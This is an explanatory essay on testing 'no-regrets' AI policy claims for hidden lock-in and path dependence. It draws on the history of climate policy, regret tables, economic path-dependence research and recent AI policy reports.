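# Testing "no-regrets" AI policies for hidden lock-in and path dependence

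## Where the "no-regrets" label comes from and what lock-in means

A no-regrets policy is one that its backers say is worth adopting whatever the future brings. The phrase comes from climate politics around 1990. Advisers on artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar claims for a familiar set of measures: teaching the public about AI, attracting data centres, buying computing power and setting up an expert body. They usually describe a measure's benefits and often leave out how it affects later choices.

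An imaginary education ministry gives every school an AI tutoring assistant under a five-year contract. The minister reasons that pupils will gain from knowing the technology whether AI turns out to be revolutionary or merely useful. Three years later, teachers have written their lessons around the product, pupils' records are in the supplier's format, and the exam board has changed its questions to suit. Then a better product comes out, or researchers find that the assistant harms younger children's reading. The ministry is free to leave when the contract ends, but it would have to retrain the teachers and move millions of records, so it renews. The contract may still have been a good idea, but nobody had counted the difficulty of leaving as a possible regret.

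### A phrase from climate politics

On 30 January 1989, ten days after George H. W. Bush became US president, Secretary of State James Baker spoke in Washington to delegates from more than 40 countries at a meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a new body for assessing climate science and possible responses. Few scientists doubted that greenhouse gases would warm the planet, but they disagreed about when and where. Baker did not want to wait for them to agree. "Time will not make the problem go away," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times report *40-Nation Environmental Panel*. He said governments should begin with "prudent steps that are already justified on grounds other than climate change". *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, Hecht and Tirpak's 1995 history of the negotiations, quotes this passage at more length. Baker named cuts in chlorofluorocarbons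 (the chemicals that damage the ozone layer), better energy efficiency and the replanting of forests. For example, a country that burns less oil because it uses energy more efficiently emits less carbon dioxide and also imports less oil, so it benefits even if the planet does not warm.

Baker supplied the idea, but it is doubtful that he used the words "no regrets". A later blog post, All Our Yesterdays' *January 30, 1989*, credits him with "no regrets" actions but does not quote him. The phrase does not appear in the newspaper's report or in the passages that Hecht and Tirpak reproduce. (They date the speech to February, though a State Department briefing paper puts the meeting on 30 January.) In an address to the same panel a year later, Bush (1990) praised "steps that make sense on their own merits" without using the label. Baker soon withdrew from climate policy over a possible conflict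 of interest, so he had little chance to repeat the idea.

In the summer of 1991, White House counsel C. Boyden Gray and the lawyer David Rivkin set out the administration's international proposals in a *Foreign Policy* article titled *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991). The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for Congress, cites that article as its reference for the policy in a 2009 review of US climate plans.

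"No regrets" was one of three principles behind the American position on climate change, according to Hecht and Tirpak, who both worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency: governments should take only steps that are useful in their own right, count all greenhouse gases together instead of singling out carbon dioxide, and accept no binding targets or timetables. European governments wanted targets and timetables. At a ministerial meeting in the Dutch town of Noordwijk in 1989, the United States, with support from Japan and the Soviet Union, blocked a declaration that would have set specific goals. The climate convention that governments signed in 1992 asked developed countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but did not oblige them to do so.

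The refusal came despite a 1991 finding by the US National Academy of Sciences that the country could cut or offset its emissions by between 10 and 40 per cent of their 1990 level at low cost or at a saving. If the Academy was right, cheap measures might have achieved most or all of the European target. The White House did not trust such figures. Its own Council of Economic Advisers had estimated that switching to cleaner energy would cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100. According to Hecht and Tirpak, officials also feared that population, fuel prices or economic growth might push emissions up, and that a binding promise would then force the government into expensive measures it had never meant to take.

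People have interpreted this episode in two ways. The more favorable interpretation is that the label let a divided government act despite doubt. Hecht and Tirpak treat the label as reflecting the scientific uncertainty of the time, and the State Department argued in its briefing paper that "the costs of inaction will be too high". Rafe Pomerance of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, welcomed Baker's speech as a step forward from the Reagan years but added that the decisions were still to come.

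On the harsher reading, the label was a way to avoid anything difficult. When the United States presented its climate strategy in February 1991, George Mitchell, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called it an "inaction plan". The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Assailed Over Global Warming* (1991) quotes his speech: "Delay reduces our options and increases the final cost of action." On the day Baker spoke, Bert Bolin, the Swedish scientist who chaired the IPCC, had raised a related worry that efficiency alone would not deal with the world's reliance on fossil fuels, which supplied 80 to 85 per cent of its energy.

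Later emissions figures support the critics, though less clearly than they seem to. In December 1992 the Bush administration forecast that its programmes would limit the growth of US emissions between 1990 and 2000 to between 1.4 and 6 per cent, against 13 per cent under business as usual. The actual rise was 14.3 per cent. The Clinton administration, which kept and enlarged the voluntary approach, blamed its own shortfall on unexpected economic growth and on Congress for not funding the programmes in full. The measures may therefore have worked, with economic growth outweighing their effect. The 1992 plan also added little, which is stronger evidence for the critics. The Congressional Research Service describes it as largely a compendium of actions already under way or planned, with any benefit to the climate as a bonus. The approach also meant that neither administration had to ask Congress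 for new regulatory powers.

Any no-regrets claim depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the alternative with which the policy is compared. Here, the baseline is what the United States would have done otherwise. If it would have done nothing, the country gained some efficient lighting and some landfill rules that were worth having anyway. If it would have adopted a binding target, the label may have delayed climate action by a decade. The E&E News article *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy* quotes a critic of the Republican Party's course who believes the second path was open under Bush: "This issue could have gone either way." That is one person's hindsight, and it cannot settle the matter.

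Both camps feared being trapped, the White House by a promise it could not get out of and Mitchell by a delay that nobody could make up.

### From cutting emissions to living with a changed climate

In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC turned the "no-regrets" slogan into an accounting rule. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options* defines these options as emission cuts with negative net costs, meaning that their direct and indirect benefits outweigh what they cost. By convention, these benefits exclude the climate damage that the cuts prevent. Suppose a town spends $100,000 on efficient street lamps and saves $120,000 on electricity over their life. The lamps qualify because their net cost is minus $20,000 without counting any benefit to the climate.

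Economists disagreed about whether no-regrets options exist, since a town that could save $20,000 would presumably have done so already. Analysts who model a whole economy from the top down usually assume that it already runs efficiently, so they find that every emission cut costs something. Those who study particular industries from the bottom up tend to find waste and count its removal as a gain. The IPCC concluded that a no-regrets option requires both a failure in markets or institutions, such as missing information or distorted prices, and a policy that can fix the failure for less than the fix is worth. It also observed that most costing studies had left out some side effects and some implementation costs, which can make a measure look free when it is not.

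In the sentence of that assessment that matters most for AI policy, the IPCC noted that a broader definition could also require that a no-regrets policy should not, in hindsight, have ruled out even better outcomes through lock-in or irreversible effects. Researchers who studied emission cuts had not taken up the idea. An earlier IPCC list of desirable climate actions, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, had come closer to this definition. It included measures that were worthwhile for other reasons and, separately, measures that were "flexible and phased, so that they can be easily modified" as understanding improved. The accounting rule kept only the first condition.

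Meanwhile the label spread from cutting emissions to adaptation, which means adjusting to a changed climate. In 2004 the newspaper reporter who writes the blog Inkstain used it to explain the findings of a group at Sandia, a US national laboratory. Helping poor, dry countries secure their water supplies would protect them in a drought, whether natural or caused by greenhouse warming, and would do some good even without one. This justification differed slightly from the one for energy-saving programmes, which relies on side benefits, because the main benefit of a water programme would occur in nearly every future.

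Adaptation also made the missing condition harder to ignore, since securing water can mean building a dam, and a dam sized for the wrong rainfall remains in place. Specialists call adaptation that backfires "maladaptation", which the IPCC's *Annex I*, a glossary from 2022, defines as action that may raise the risk of bad climate outcomes or leave people worse off, usually unintentionally. The older meaning of no-regrets is still in use, however. NAB, Vanuatu's national climate board, applies the term to emission cuts whose other benefits at least cover their cost to society, and also calls them "measures worth doing anyway".

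### Six terms for how earlier choices bind later ones

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. For example, the first few people to cut the corner of a public lawn flatten the grass, and later walkers follow the flattened line. After a year, there is a track whose position depends on who happened to come first. This need not be harmful, since the track may be as good as any other.

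Lock-in is a state in which changing course has become so expensive or disruptive that people leave a better alternative unused. For example, a family that heats its house with oil might be better served over twenty years by a heat pump, but keeps using oil because the radiators are the wrong size and the floors would have to come up. The IPCC's glossary uses the word more widely, for any situation in which past developments determine or constrain a system's future. Almost everything meets that definition, so it is hard to use as a test. Under the narrower definition, an investigator can look for a better alternative and for the expense or disruption that keeps people from switching to it.

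Sunk costs and switching costs are easy to confuse. A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that changing course can't recover. Someone who wakes with a fever on the day of a concert has lost the price of the ticket whether or not they go, so the price is no reason to go, though many people treat it as one. A switching cost is the money or effort needed to move from one supplier, system or rule to another. A customer who changes banks, for example, has to redirect their salary and every regular payment. That effort still lies ahead, so it is a sound reason to hesitate. Officials who defend a project by pointing to the millions already spent on it are treating a sunk cost as a switching cost.

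Entrenchment is the gain in power or position that lets an actor defend an arrangement against later change. For example, a club secretary who draws up the agenda and maintains the membership list can stop a proposal to rotate the job from reaching a vote. Money may not help here, because the secretary is actively trying to stay, whereas changing banks is only tedious.

Option value is the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. Suppose a woman moves to a new town for a job that is equally likely to become permanent or to end after a year. If she buys a flat immediately, she gains $10,000 compared with renting throughout if the job lasts, but loses $30,000 if it ends and she has to sell in a hurry. On average she would lose $10,000, so if she had to make a final decision now, she would do better to keep renting. But she can also rent for a year and buy only if the job becomes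 permanent. Say the extra year of rent reduces her gain to $6,000 if the job lasts, and she loses nothing if it ends. Her average gain is then $3,000, which is the value of being able to wait. This figure assumes the flat will still be for sale next year. If prices in the town are rising fast, waiting also reduces her options, which was Mitchell's complaint about the climate.

### Compute, data centres and the difficulty of forecasting AI

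Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over enormous quantities of data until its answers improve, and each question someone asks the model then uses more compute. A data centre houses these chips, often many thousands of them, along with the power supply and cooling they need. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city. Newer chips overtake the old ones within a few years, while the building, the power lines and any power station behind them can last for decades. A government that helps pay for a data centre is therefore making a long-term commitment to a technology that changes quickly.

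AI policymakers also know less about the future than the climate negotiators did. The negotiators had the scientist David Keeling's continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii, which showed a rise from about 315 parts per million in the late 1950s to about 350 by 1988. They argued about the consequences of the rise but hardly disputed the rise itself. AI researchers have plenty of tests of what models can do, but no agreed way to turn a test score into a forecast for jobs, crime or economic growth. Models improve within months, while a law can take years to pass, and developers often know more about the next generation of systems than the officials writing rules for it. Even the demand for compute could rise or fall, because better methods reduce the computing a given task needs, while cheaper AI encourages people to use more of it. This uncertainty makes a measure that helps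 in every future very attractive to ministers, but it also makes it much harder to know whether a particular measure would do so.

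## Stating exactly what a no-regrets claim promises

Nobody can check a no-regrets claim until its backers say what would make it false. People use the phrase in at least four senses, and a policy can satisfy one of them while failing another:

- In the loose sense, the policy does better than doing nothing in every future its backers consider.
- In the strict sense, it does at least as well as every other available option in each of those futures, so its regret is always zero.
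- In the least-regret sense, it may do badly in some future, but its largest regret is smaller than that of any other option.
- In the side-benefit sense, it is worth its cost even without the benefit that is its main purpose. The IPCC's 2001 rule for emission cuts works this way.

Few policies could be "no-regrets" in the strict sense. A minister who uses the term only in the loose sense can still leave an audience thinking that no better choice existed.

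### The school contract in numbers

The imaginary education ministry that wants an AI tutoring assistant in every school could buy one-year licences instead of signing the five-year contract, and require that pupils' records stay in a format other products can read. The licences cost more per pupil, so they bring less benefit than the contract if AI improves slowly or steadily. But if AI improves fast, the ministry can move to a much better assistant within a year, while under the contract it would keep paying for an outdated one. The table gives invented net benefits in millions of dollars.

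| Option | Slow AI progress | Steady AI progress | Fast AI progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now (five-year contract) | 5 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Flexible version (one-year licences) | 2 | 15 | 60 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

An option's regret in a given future is the difference between what it yields and what the best available option would have yielded. With fast progress, the best option yields 60 and the contract yields 10, so the contract's regret is 50. With slow or steady progress, the contract is the best option and its regret is zero. The licences have regrets of 3, 5 and 0.

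The contract beats doing nothing in all three futures, so it passes the loose sense. Both the contract and the licences fail the strict sense, because neither is the best option in every future. The licences win in the least-regret sense, because their largest regret is $5 million and the contract's is $50 million. A minister who signs the contract can truthfully say that schools will gain whatever happens, but may still cost them $50 million compared with the licences, which were available on the same day. This loss appears only when the contract is compared with the licences instead of with doing nothing. On that comparison, the contract gains $3 million if progress is slow and $5 million if it is steady, but loses $50 million if it is fast.

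Leaving an option off the list has the same effect. If nobody at the ministry thinks of one-year licences, the contract is the best option in every future and counts as no-regrets even in the strict sense, though the schools are no better off. Leaving out a future can also produce this result, because without the fast column the contract is again best everywhere. Anyone testing a no-regrets claim therefore has to look for missing options and futures before checking the arithmetic.

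The table combines all the benefits, so it doesn't show whether the contract is no-regrets in the side-benefit sense. Suppose the contract costs $30 million and saves teachers marking time worth $32 million. It would then have a net benefit of $2 million even if pupils learned nothing about AI, but it would still do $50 million worse than the licences if progress were fast. The side-benefit rule specifies which benefits to count, but not which alternatives to consider.

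The least-regret sense also has a weakness, because it ignores probability. It favours the licences even if the chance of fast progress is only one in a thousand. On average benefit, the contract comes out ahead if that chance is below about 6 per cent, and the licences do if it is above about 9 per cent. Between those figures, the answer depends on how likely slow progress is compared with steady progress. A ministry that could defend an estimate of 2 per cent would have a good reason to sign the contract. The least-regret rule makes more sense when experts can't agree on the odds, which is roughly the position with AI.

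The rule sometimes favours the larger step. In *Regret-based global coastal adaptation decision-making under sea level uncertainty*, Estevez, Feke and colleagues (2026) modelled how the world's coasts might adapt to rising seas. They defined regret as the difference in cost between a strategy and the best possible outcome, and compared a regret-based rule with one that minimises cost. Where the regret-based rule changed the strategy for a stretch of coast, it usually led to more adaptation, mainly through retreat to higher ground. Total spending on adaptation stayed about the same, while flood damage fell by between 3 and 50 per cent. These gains may be optimistic, because the model assumes that adaptation happens immediately everywhere.

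### What climate specialists left vague

Climate adaptation specialists used the "no-regrets" label for years with little argument over its meaning. Preston, Mustelin and Maloney, in *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide*, searched for eight common rules of thumb in work on adaptation published between 2003 and 2012. They found 108 documents that used no-regrets language or similar terms such as "low regrets" and "win-win". Of these, 71 endorsed the idea, 3 criticised it, and the other 34 took no clear side or were irrelevant.

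The sample was not neutral, since the researchers picked rules that they or their colleagues had already criticised and built their search terms from examples they knew. But the same method did find disagreement about whether reacting to climate damage is worse than planning ahead. Of the documents that took a side, half endorsed that view and half questioned it. So the near-absence of criticism of no-regrets measures is probably real.

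Some writers who endorsed the label used it in the side-benefit sense, and others, perhaps more of them, used it in the loose sense. Preston and colleagues also found that writers were vague about whose regret they meant. A flood wall can leave a city's residents with nothing to regret while pushing the water into a village downstream. Totals conceal this kind of loss. If progress is slow, the $5 million that the tutoring contract yields could be a $25 million gain for the supplier minus a $20 million loss for the schools.

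A no-regrets claim can also overlook opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the same money or effort could have achieved. Comparing a measure with doing nothing leaves this out, because it treats the money as having no other use. Preston and colleagues find it hard to think of a measure that is truly free of regret, because the label implies that any opportunity costs and harm to outsiders are acceptable or offset by other benefits, and that the people affected largely agree on the measure.

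Preston and colleagues also warn of "single action bias", in which people demand less further action once they have taken a first step. The education ministry might sign its contract and announce that schools are ready for AI, after which parliament loses interest in paying for teacher training. The table has no column for that loss. Preston and colleagues take the idea from earlier research and do not measure how often it happens in climate policy, so it is a risk to check for, not an established effect of every first step. They still want officials to take no-regrets measures, but argue that these are cautious by nature, soon reach their limits and need more ambitious measures to follow quickly. Officials who name those later measures at the start give the public less reason to think the job is done.

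### A no-regrets policy need not be reversible

A measure can be worthwhile in every future and still be very hard to undo. The French climate researcher Stéphane Hallegatte kept these two properties apart in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008), which examines five methods for making long-lived investments when nobody knows the future climate:

- choosing "no-regret" strategies, which bring benefits even if the climate does not change
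- favouring reversible and flexible options
- buying safety margins in new investments
- using "soft" strategies, such as long-term planning, in place of construction
- shortening the period that each decision covers

A no-regret measure can still be hard to reverse. Hallegatte's slides, *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change*, list no-regret and reversible strategies as separate methods, with better building standards as an example of the first and stricter land-use plans as an example of the second. A house built to a higher standard may be worth having in any climate, but it will stand for decades. A council that bans building on a flood plain can lift the ban next year, whereas it could hardly remove a housing estate. But if the floods never come, the ban will have kept useful land empty for nothing.

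The slides also give the example of Paris. Planners in 2010 do not know whether the city's climate will become like that of Bordeaux or Córdoba in southern Spain, and the example assumes they will find out in 2025. One option is to provide air conditioning only for vulnerable people. If the milder climate arrives, the city suffers little harm. If the hotter one arrives, air conditioning spreads everywhere, energy bills rise, and the city faces large costs to retrofit buildings that are no longer suitable. Hallegatte labels this outcome lock-in. The other option is to change building standards and the city's layout immediately, which limits the damage if the climate is hot but wastes part of the investment if it is mild.

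The city could regret either choice, and the modest step is the one that locks it in. A small or cheap commitment can still be hard to reverse, so an analyst has to check separately whether a later government could undo it and what that would cost.

### Who calls AI measures "no-regrets"

Several organisations applied the no-regrets label to AI in 2025 and 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, gives one of the more explicit definitions. In September 2025 the federation held a meeting in the Capitol on artificial general intelligence, a disputed term for AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The roughly 80 attendees favoured no-regrets actions, meaning steps that improve the government's preparedness "without requiring confident predictions about AI timelines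 or outcomes". The main example was contingency planning, including wargames in which officials rehearse a crisis.

Wargames have a good claim to the no-regrets label because an exercise ends within days, costs little, and gives officials some practice even if the crisis never comes. The definition is loose, because it sets no baseline and does not list the futures in which a step has to be beneficial. The federation's separate menu of policy options includes a coordination hub for AI risk, modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center. It does not call the hub a no-regrets measure, although its conclusion counts better coordination between agencies among such actions. A permanent hub would be harder to undo than a wargame because it would have staff, a budget and a share of other agencies' work, so the argument for wargames does not carry over to it.

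The nonprofit Partnership on AI defines its futures more clearly in *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026). Before a July 2026 workshop, it asked participants to help find no-regrets actions on jobs and the economy, meaning actions worth taking in either of two scenarios for 2030. In the "Slow" scenario, AI improves at a decreasing pace and mostly affects office work, while people quietly lose hours and secure contracts. In the "Fast" scenario, AI and robotics advance together and jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Testing against two scenarios can rule out some bad policies, but a policy that works in both can still fail in a future between them. The 2030 date also limits the test, because a five-year contract signed in late 2026 would run past it.

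The workshop also showed that whether a policy counts as no-regrets can depend on whose regret is considered. Its 46 participants were split into two tracks, one on the United States and one on the rest of the world. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that the US track generally made training a priority in both scenarios. Participants in the global track were more likely to see training as relevant mainly if progress was slow, and leaned towards public investment and social protection if it was fast. Many of them would therefore not have seen training as a no-regrets measure, as the US track generally did. Many participants also doubted that the proposals were enough for the disruption in the Fast scenario. Preston and colleagues make a similar point about climate measures that are too cautious for the problem.

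In business, the label can mean little more than "a good place to start". *Lightning Round on Power's Future* (2025), in the power-industry trade publication Fortnightly Magazine, asked staff at the consultancy Guidehouse for "no-regrets AI use cases". Nicole Fry suggested customer service, routine staff tasks such as filling in forms, and paperwork for regulators. She was discussing how companies adopt AI, and she did not compare these uses with alternatives in any particular future. She did advise utilities to begin with tools that improve customer service without fully replacing their core systems, because those systems are hard to change. Following that advice should also make it cheaper to drop a tool that works poorly.

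American grid planners use the more careful phrase "least-regrets". *Transmission Planning with Large Loads* (Pfeifenberger, Lasher and Okullo, 2026) recommends this approach for the power lines that data centres and other large users need. It advises planners to choose projects that work well in several plausible futures and limit the harm when events turn out differently, but it does not promise that nobody will lose. Unlike the no-regrets claims above, it also names the alternatives, proposing that planners compare a string of local repairs with regional upgrades built in stages and with larger or more flexible projects.

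Pfeifenberger and colleagues add a "future-fit" check of whether a project needed soon would leave good options for expanding the grid if demand kept growing. This comes close to the IPCC's neglected condition on lock-in, but the check guards mainly against building too little. They also warn that many proposed projects may not go ahead, so the wider comparison across futures has to cover the case where the demand never arrives.

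### Similar promises without the label

Other organisations make much the same promise in different words. *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, makes the most ambitious one. It recommends twenty policies that it says perform well in all five of its AI futures, which range from "Plateau", in which progress slows, to "Takeoff", in which AI systems automate their own improvement. The policies include zones with faster permits for data centres, higher pay for AI experts in government, and a jointly governed European AI laboratory.

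CFG is unusually open about its method. Evaluators rated more than forty proposals for urgency, political prospects, difficulty and robustness across the five futures. They also gave their overall confidence in each proposal and voted for their ten favourites. None of these ratings compares a proposal with a smaller or reversible version of itself, so the tutoring contract could have scored well. If three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in a particular future, CFG flagged the proposal as potentially controversial. A policy could therefore "perform well" across all the futures and still do real harm in one.

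The promise also depends on governments adopting the whole package. CFG warns against picking individual measures and says that adopting only part of the programme risks leaving Europe with fragmented capabilities. For example, a joint laboratory needs the computing power from the special zones. Few governments carry out every item on a list of twenty, especially when some require action by EU institutions and others by member states. A country that carried out half of them could not rely on the claim that all twenty work together.

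CFG also points out that today's policies help determine which future occurs, which complicates any regret table. The table for the tutoring contract assumes that the contract doesn't affect the pace of AI. That is reasonable for one country's schools, but much less so for a large public investment in AI development. Britain's Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), deals with the problem by leaving any British government response out of its scenarios, so that officials can test their own policies against them. Its five scenarios, grouped by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, would serve well as the columns of a regret table. The office gives no probabilities, so officials would have to supply their own or choose a rule that doesn't need them.

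Some claims that sound similar promise much less. The economists Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) write that policies robust to different scenarios "would be especially valuable", without claiming that anyone has found one. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, told a working group set up by California's governor that transparency "can be a low-cost, high-impact" measure when done thoughtfully. A low-cost measure can still be worse than an available alternative. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, likewise promise "win-win" proposals that would reduce risk without much effect on innovation.

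Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) groups some proposals under the heading "nearly all scenarios", including grants for workplace training and faster permits for data centres and power lines. It says only that advocates of these policies think they merit consideration almost regardless of how disruptive AI proves to be, and it notes that the ideas are not necessarily Anthropic's own positions. However, Anthropic says it has consistently argued for faster permits, and it needs data centres to train and run its models. This interest is a reason to ask who would pay for the power lines if demand fell short, though it does not make the argument wrong.

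By June 2026 the company had gone further. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) calls for investment now in "measures that make sense in any scenario" and sets out three levels of disruption, with unemployment at about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent, and above any historical peak. It also acknowledges that some measures suited to a short shock could make matters worse in a lasting one "by entrenching the link between income and employment". For example, a subsidy available only through a job helps people while jobs are plentiful. If work became permanently scarce, the subsidy would miss those who needed it most, and the employers and workers who still received it would have a reason to defend it.

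A measure that makes one future worse does not meet even the loose definition of no-regrets. Anthropic responds that it expects to phase out some of its early measures if unemployment moves towards the highest level. Its claim therefore holds only if a government can withdraw a benefit that people have come to rely on while many of them are losing their jobs.

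## Tracing how an early commitment binds later decisions

A government that promises to withdraw a measure later is predicting that it will still be able to, which depends on what has come to rely on the measure by then. Once an analyst has established what a no-regrets claim promises, the second step is to identify how the measure could bind later decisions and what sign would show it. An official can check a specific claim such as "leaving would mean retraining 40,000 teachers", whereas "this might lock us in" is too vague to check.

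Five channels cover most cases, and one measure can bind through several of them.

| Channel | What holds the measure in place | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Physical assets | Keeping the equipment costs less than replacing it, or other equipment has to fit it | It will last far longer than anyone can forecast the need for it |
| Contracts and legal promises | Leaving brings a penalty, or changing the rule takes a large majority | Payments continue even if nobody uses the service |
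| Increasing returns | Each new user or supplier makes the same system more attractive to the next | Data, training or add-ons work with only one system |
| Policy feedback | People who gain from the measure organise to defend it | A few people gain a lot each, while many pay a little each |
| Habits, skills and expectations | People have learned one way of working and expect others to keep to it | Nobody practises the old method any more |

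A sign of lock-in is a reason to look for a more flexible version of the measure, but it does not prove that the measure is bad.

### Equipment and contracts

Suppose an old power station makes electricity for $40 a unit, while a new one would cost $45 a unit, $20 to build and $25 to run. The owner has already paid for the old station, so keeping it is cheaper than replacing it, even if nobody starting afresh would choose it. The economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out.

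The effect lasts much longer when equipment has to fit other equipment. The British engineer George Stephenson built early railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked with that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle. Most engineers since then have favoured a wider one. But track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever remains, so a railway can eventually replace all of its track and wheels without ever having a convenient time to change gauge. New lines also copied the gauge of the lines they joined. None of Stephenson's equipment is still running, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use his gauge. An analyst looking at a data centre should therefore ask what else people will build to fit it, as well as how long the building will stand.

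Contracts and laws are binding because someone wants them to be, and Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, describes two motives. A government may fear that its rivals will undo its work after an election, and may be able to stop them only by binding itself as well. Or it may benefit from being unable to reverse its decisions. For example, a country's economy will grow faster if its monarch cannot seize people's wealth, so the monarch may benefit from giving parliament control of taxes. A binding clause can therefore be what made a deal possible, and an analyst who finds one should ask what the government got in return.

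In 2007, after years of drought, Melbourne's reservoirs were less than a third full, and the Victorian government decided to build a large desalination plant and a pipeline to bring in river water from the north. The projects combined a long-lived asset with a long contract. *Maladaptation* (Barnett and O'Neill, 2010) uses them to illustrate five ways adapting to climate change can backfire: it can raise greenhouse gas emissions, fall hardest on vulnerable people, cost more than the alternatives, weaken the incentive to adapt, and set a path that narrows later choices. Desalination, for instance, uses a lot of electricity, and a city with plenty of desalinated water has less reason to save water.

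The drought ended before builders finished the plant in 2012, and the state ordered no water from it until 2016, though it had to pay the operator throughout. If Melbourne had never needed the water, the plant would have become a stranded asset, meaning equipment that loses its use before its cost has been recovered. The city has since drawn on it in several years. The idle years do not show that the plant was a mistake, because standby capacity can be valuable even when it is not used. It is fairer to compare the plant with a smaller one, or with one that engineers designed at once but built only if the drought continued.

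### How early chance can pick a winner

Under increasing returns, each adoption makes the next more worthwhile. Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur: set-up costs that more users can share, skill that comes with practice, the benefit of using what others use, and people's wish to back the eventual winner.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents a simple model of how this can let a technology dominate by luck. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, half of whom naturally prefer A and half B. The adopters arrive in random order, and each picks whichever technology offers more at that moment and keeps it.

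Ten schools choosing between two AI tutoring assistants can show the model at work. Five schools prefer A and five prefer B. A school gets 10 points from its favourite and 8 from the other, plus 1 point for every school that already uses the same assistant. The preferences come from an example in Puffert's survey, but there it takes ten adoptions to add a point. One possible order of arrival begins like this:

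| School | Favourite | Points from A | Points from B | Choice | Total users (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1–0 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 1–1 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 2–1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 3–1 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 4–1 |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 5–1 |

The sixth school prefers B, but it gets more from A because four schools already use it. Every later school will make the same choice, so A ends with nine schools out of ten. B ends with nine if the same ten schools arrive in a different order, starting with one that prefers B, one that prefers A, and then three that prefer B. The schools' preferences are the same in both cases, and neither assistant is better overall. A lead of three is enough to decide the outcome, and Arthur shows that if adopters keep arriving at random, one assistant is certain to get a decisive lead eventually, though nobody can predict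 which.

Lock-in depends on returns that keep increasing as more people adopt a technology. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. Newcomers then turn to whichever option is behind, and the competing options share the market. They can also share it if the benefit of extra users levels off. An analyst who sees that a product is popular therefore still has to check that each new user raises its value to the next, and that this will continue.

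In the ten-school example, chance decides who wins but does no overall harm. In another version of Arthur's model, there is harm overall. Every adopter has the same payoffs. A starts at 10 points and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. If newcomers consider only current payoffs, they all choose A. The first hundred adopters then receive 1,450 points in total, whereas B would have given them 1,750.

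Correcting the mistake also becomes more expensive as more people choose A. At the start, a subsidy of just over 6 points would persuade an adopter to take B. After fifty people have chosen A, A offers 15 points and B still offers 4, so the subsidy has to exceed 11, and an amount that would have been ample in the first year no longer changes anyone's choice in the fifth.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives a real case, the standard typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged his machine's keys so the metal bars that struck the paper would not jam. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 machines with this layout. Rival designs soon avoided jamming in other ways. On one keyboard, a single row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

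Touch typing arrived late in the 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. Offices then bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn one, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY. An analyst should therefore look for the part of a system that is hardest to change, because people will adapt the other parts to it. In the tutoring example, this may be the teachers' lesson plans rather than the software.

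David also made the stronger claim that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He relied partly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's keyboard layout worked fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. Much of the later argument about path dependence has been over whether this was true.

### Measures that create their own defenders

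Policy feedback is the way a policy creates groups, habits and expertise that shape later politics. After some years, a state that gives film studios a tax break will have studio owners, camera crews and caterers whose income depends on it. They know what they would lose if it ended, while each taxpayer would gain too little to notice. A tax break for data centres could create similar defenders.

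Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to this kind of self-reinforcement. People who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage can grow and become entrenched. Failure is also harder to correct than in business, because customers can leave a bad restaurant for a competitor but taxpayers can't switch to another tax office. Political results are hard to measure, and voters have few ways to respond to what they learn.

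Timing also discourages politicians from changing course. The drawbacks usually arrive before the next election, and the benefits come later, often to someone else. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term shortfall in American state pensions. Stockman said he did not want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

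As evidence that organisations last, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that share if they admitted only men or only women. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades. They may have lasted because their members still valued them, rather than because of lock-in. Pierson's case for lock-in rests more on reasoning about how politics works than on data like these. He also admits that governments can sometimes order a change that a market could not coordinate, as Britain did when it adopted metric units, but he expects such escapes to be rare when switching is expensive.

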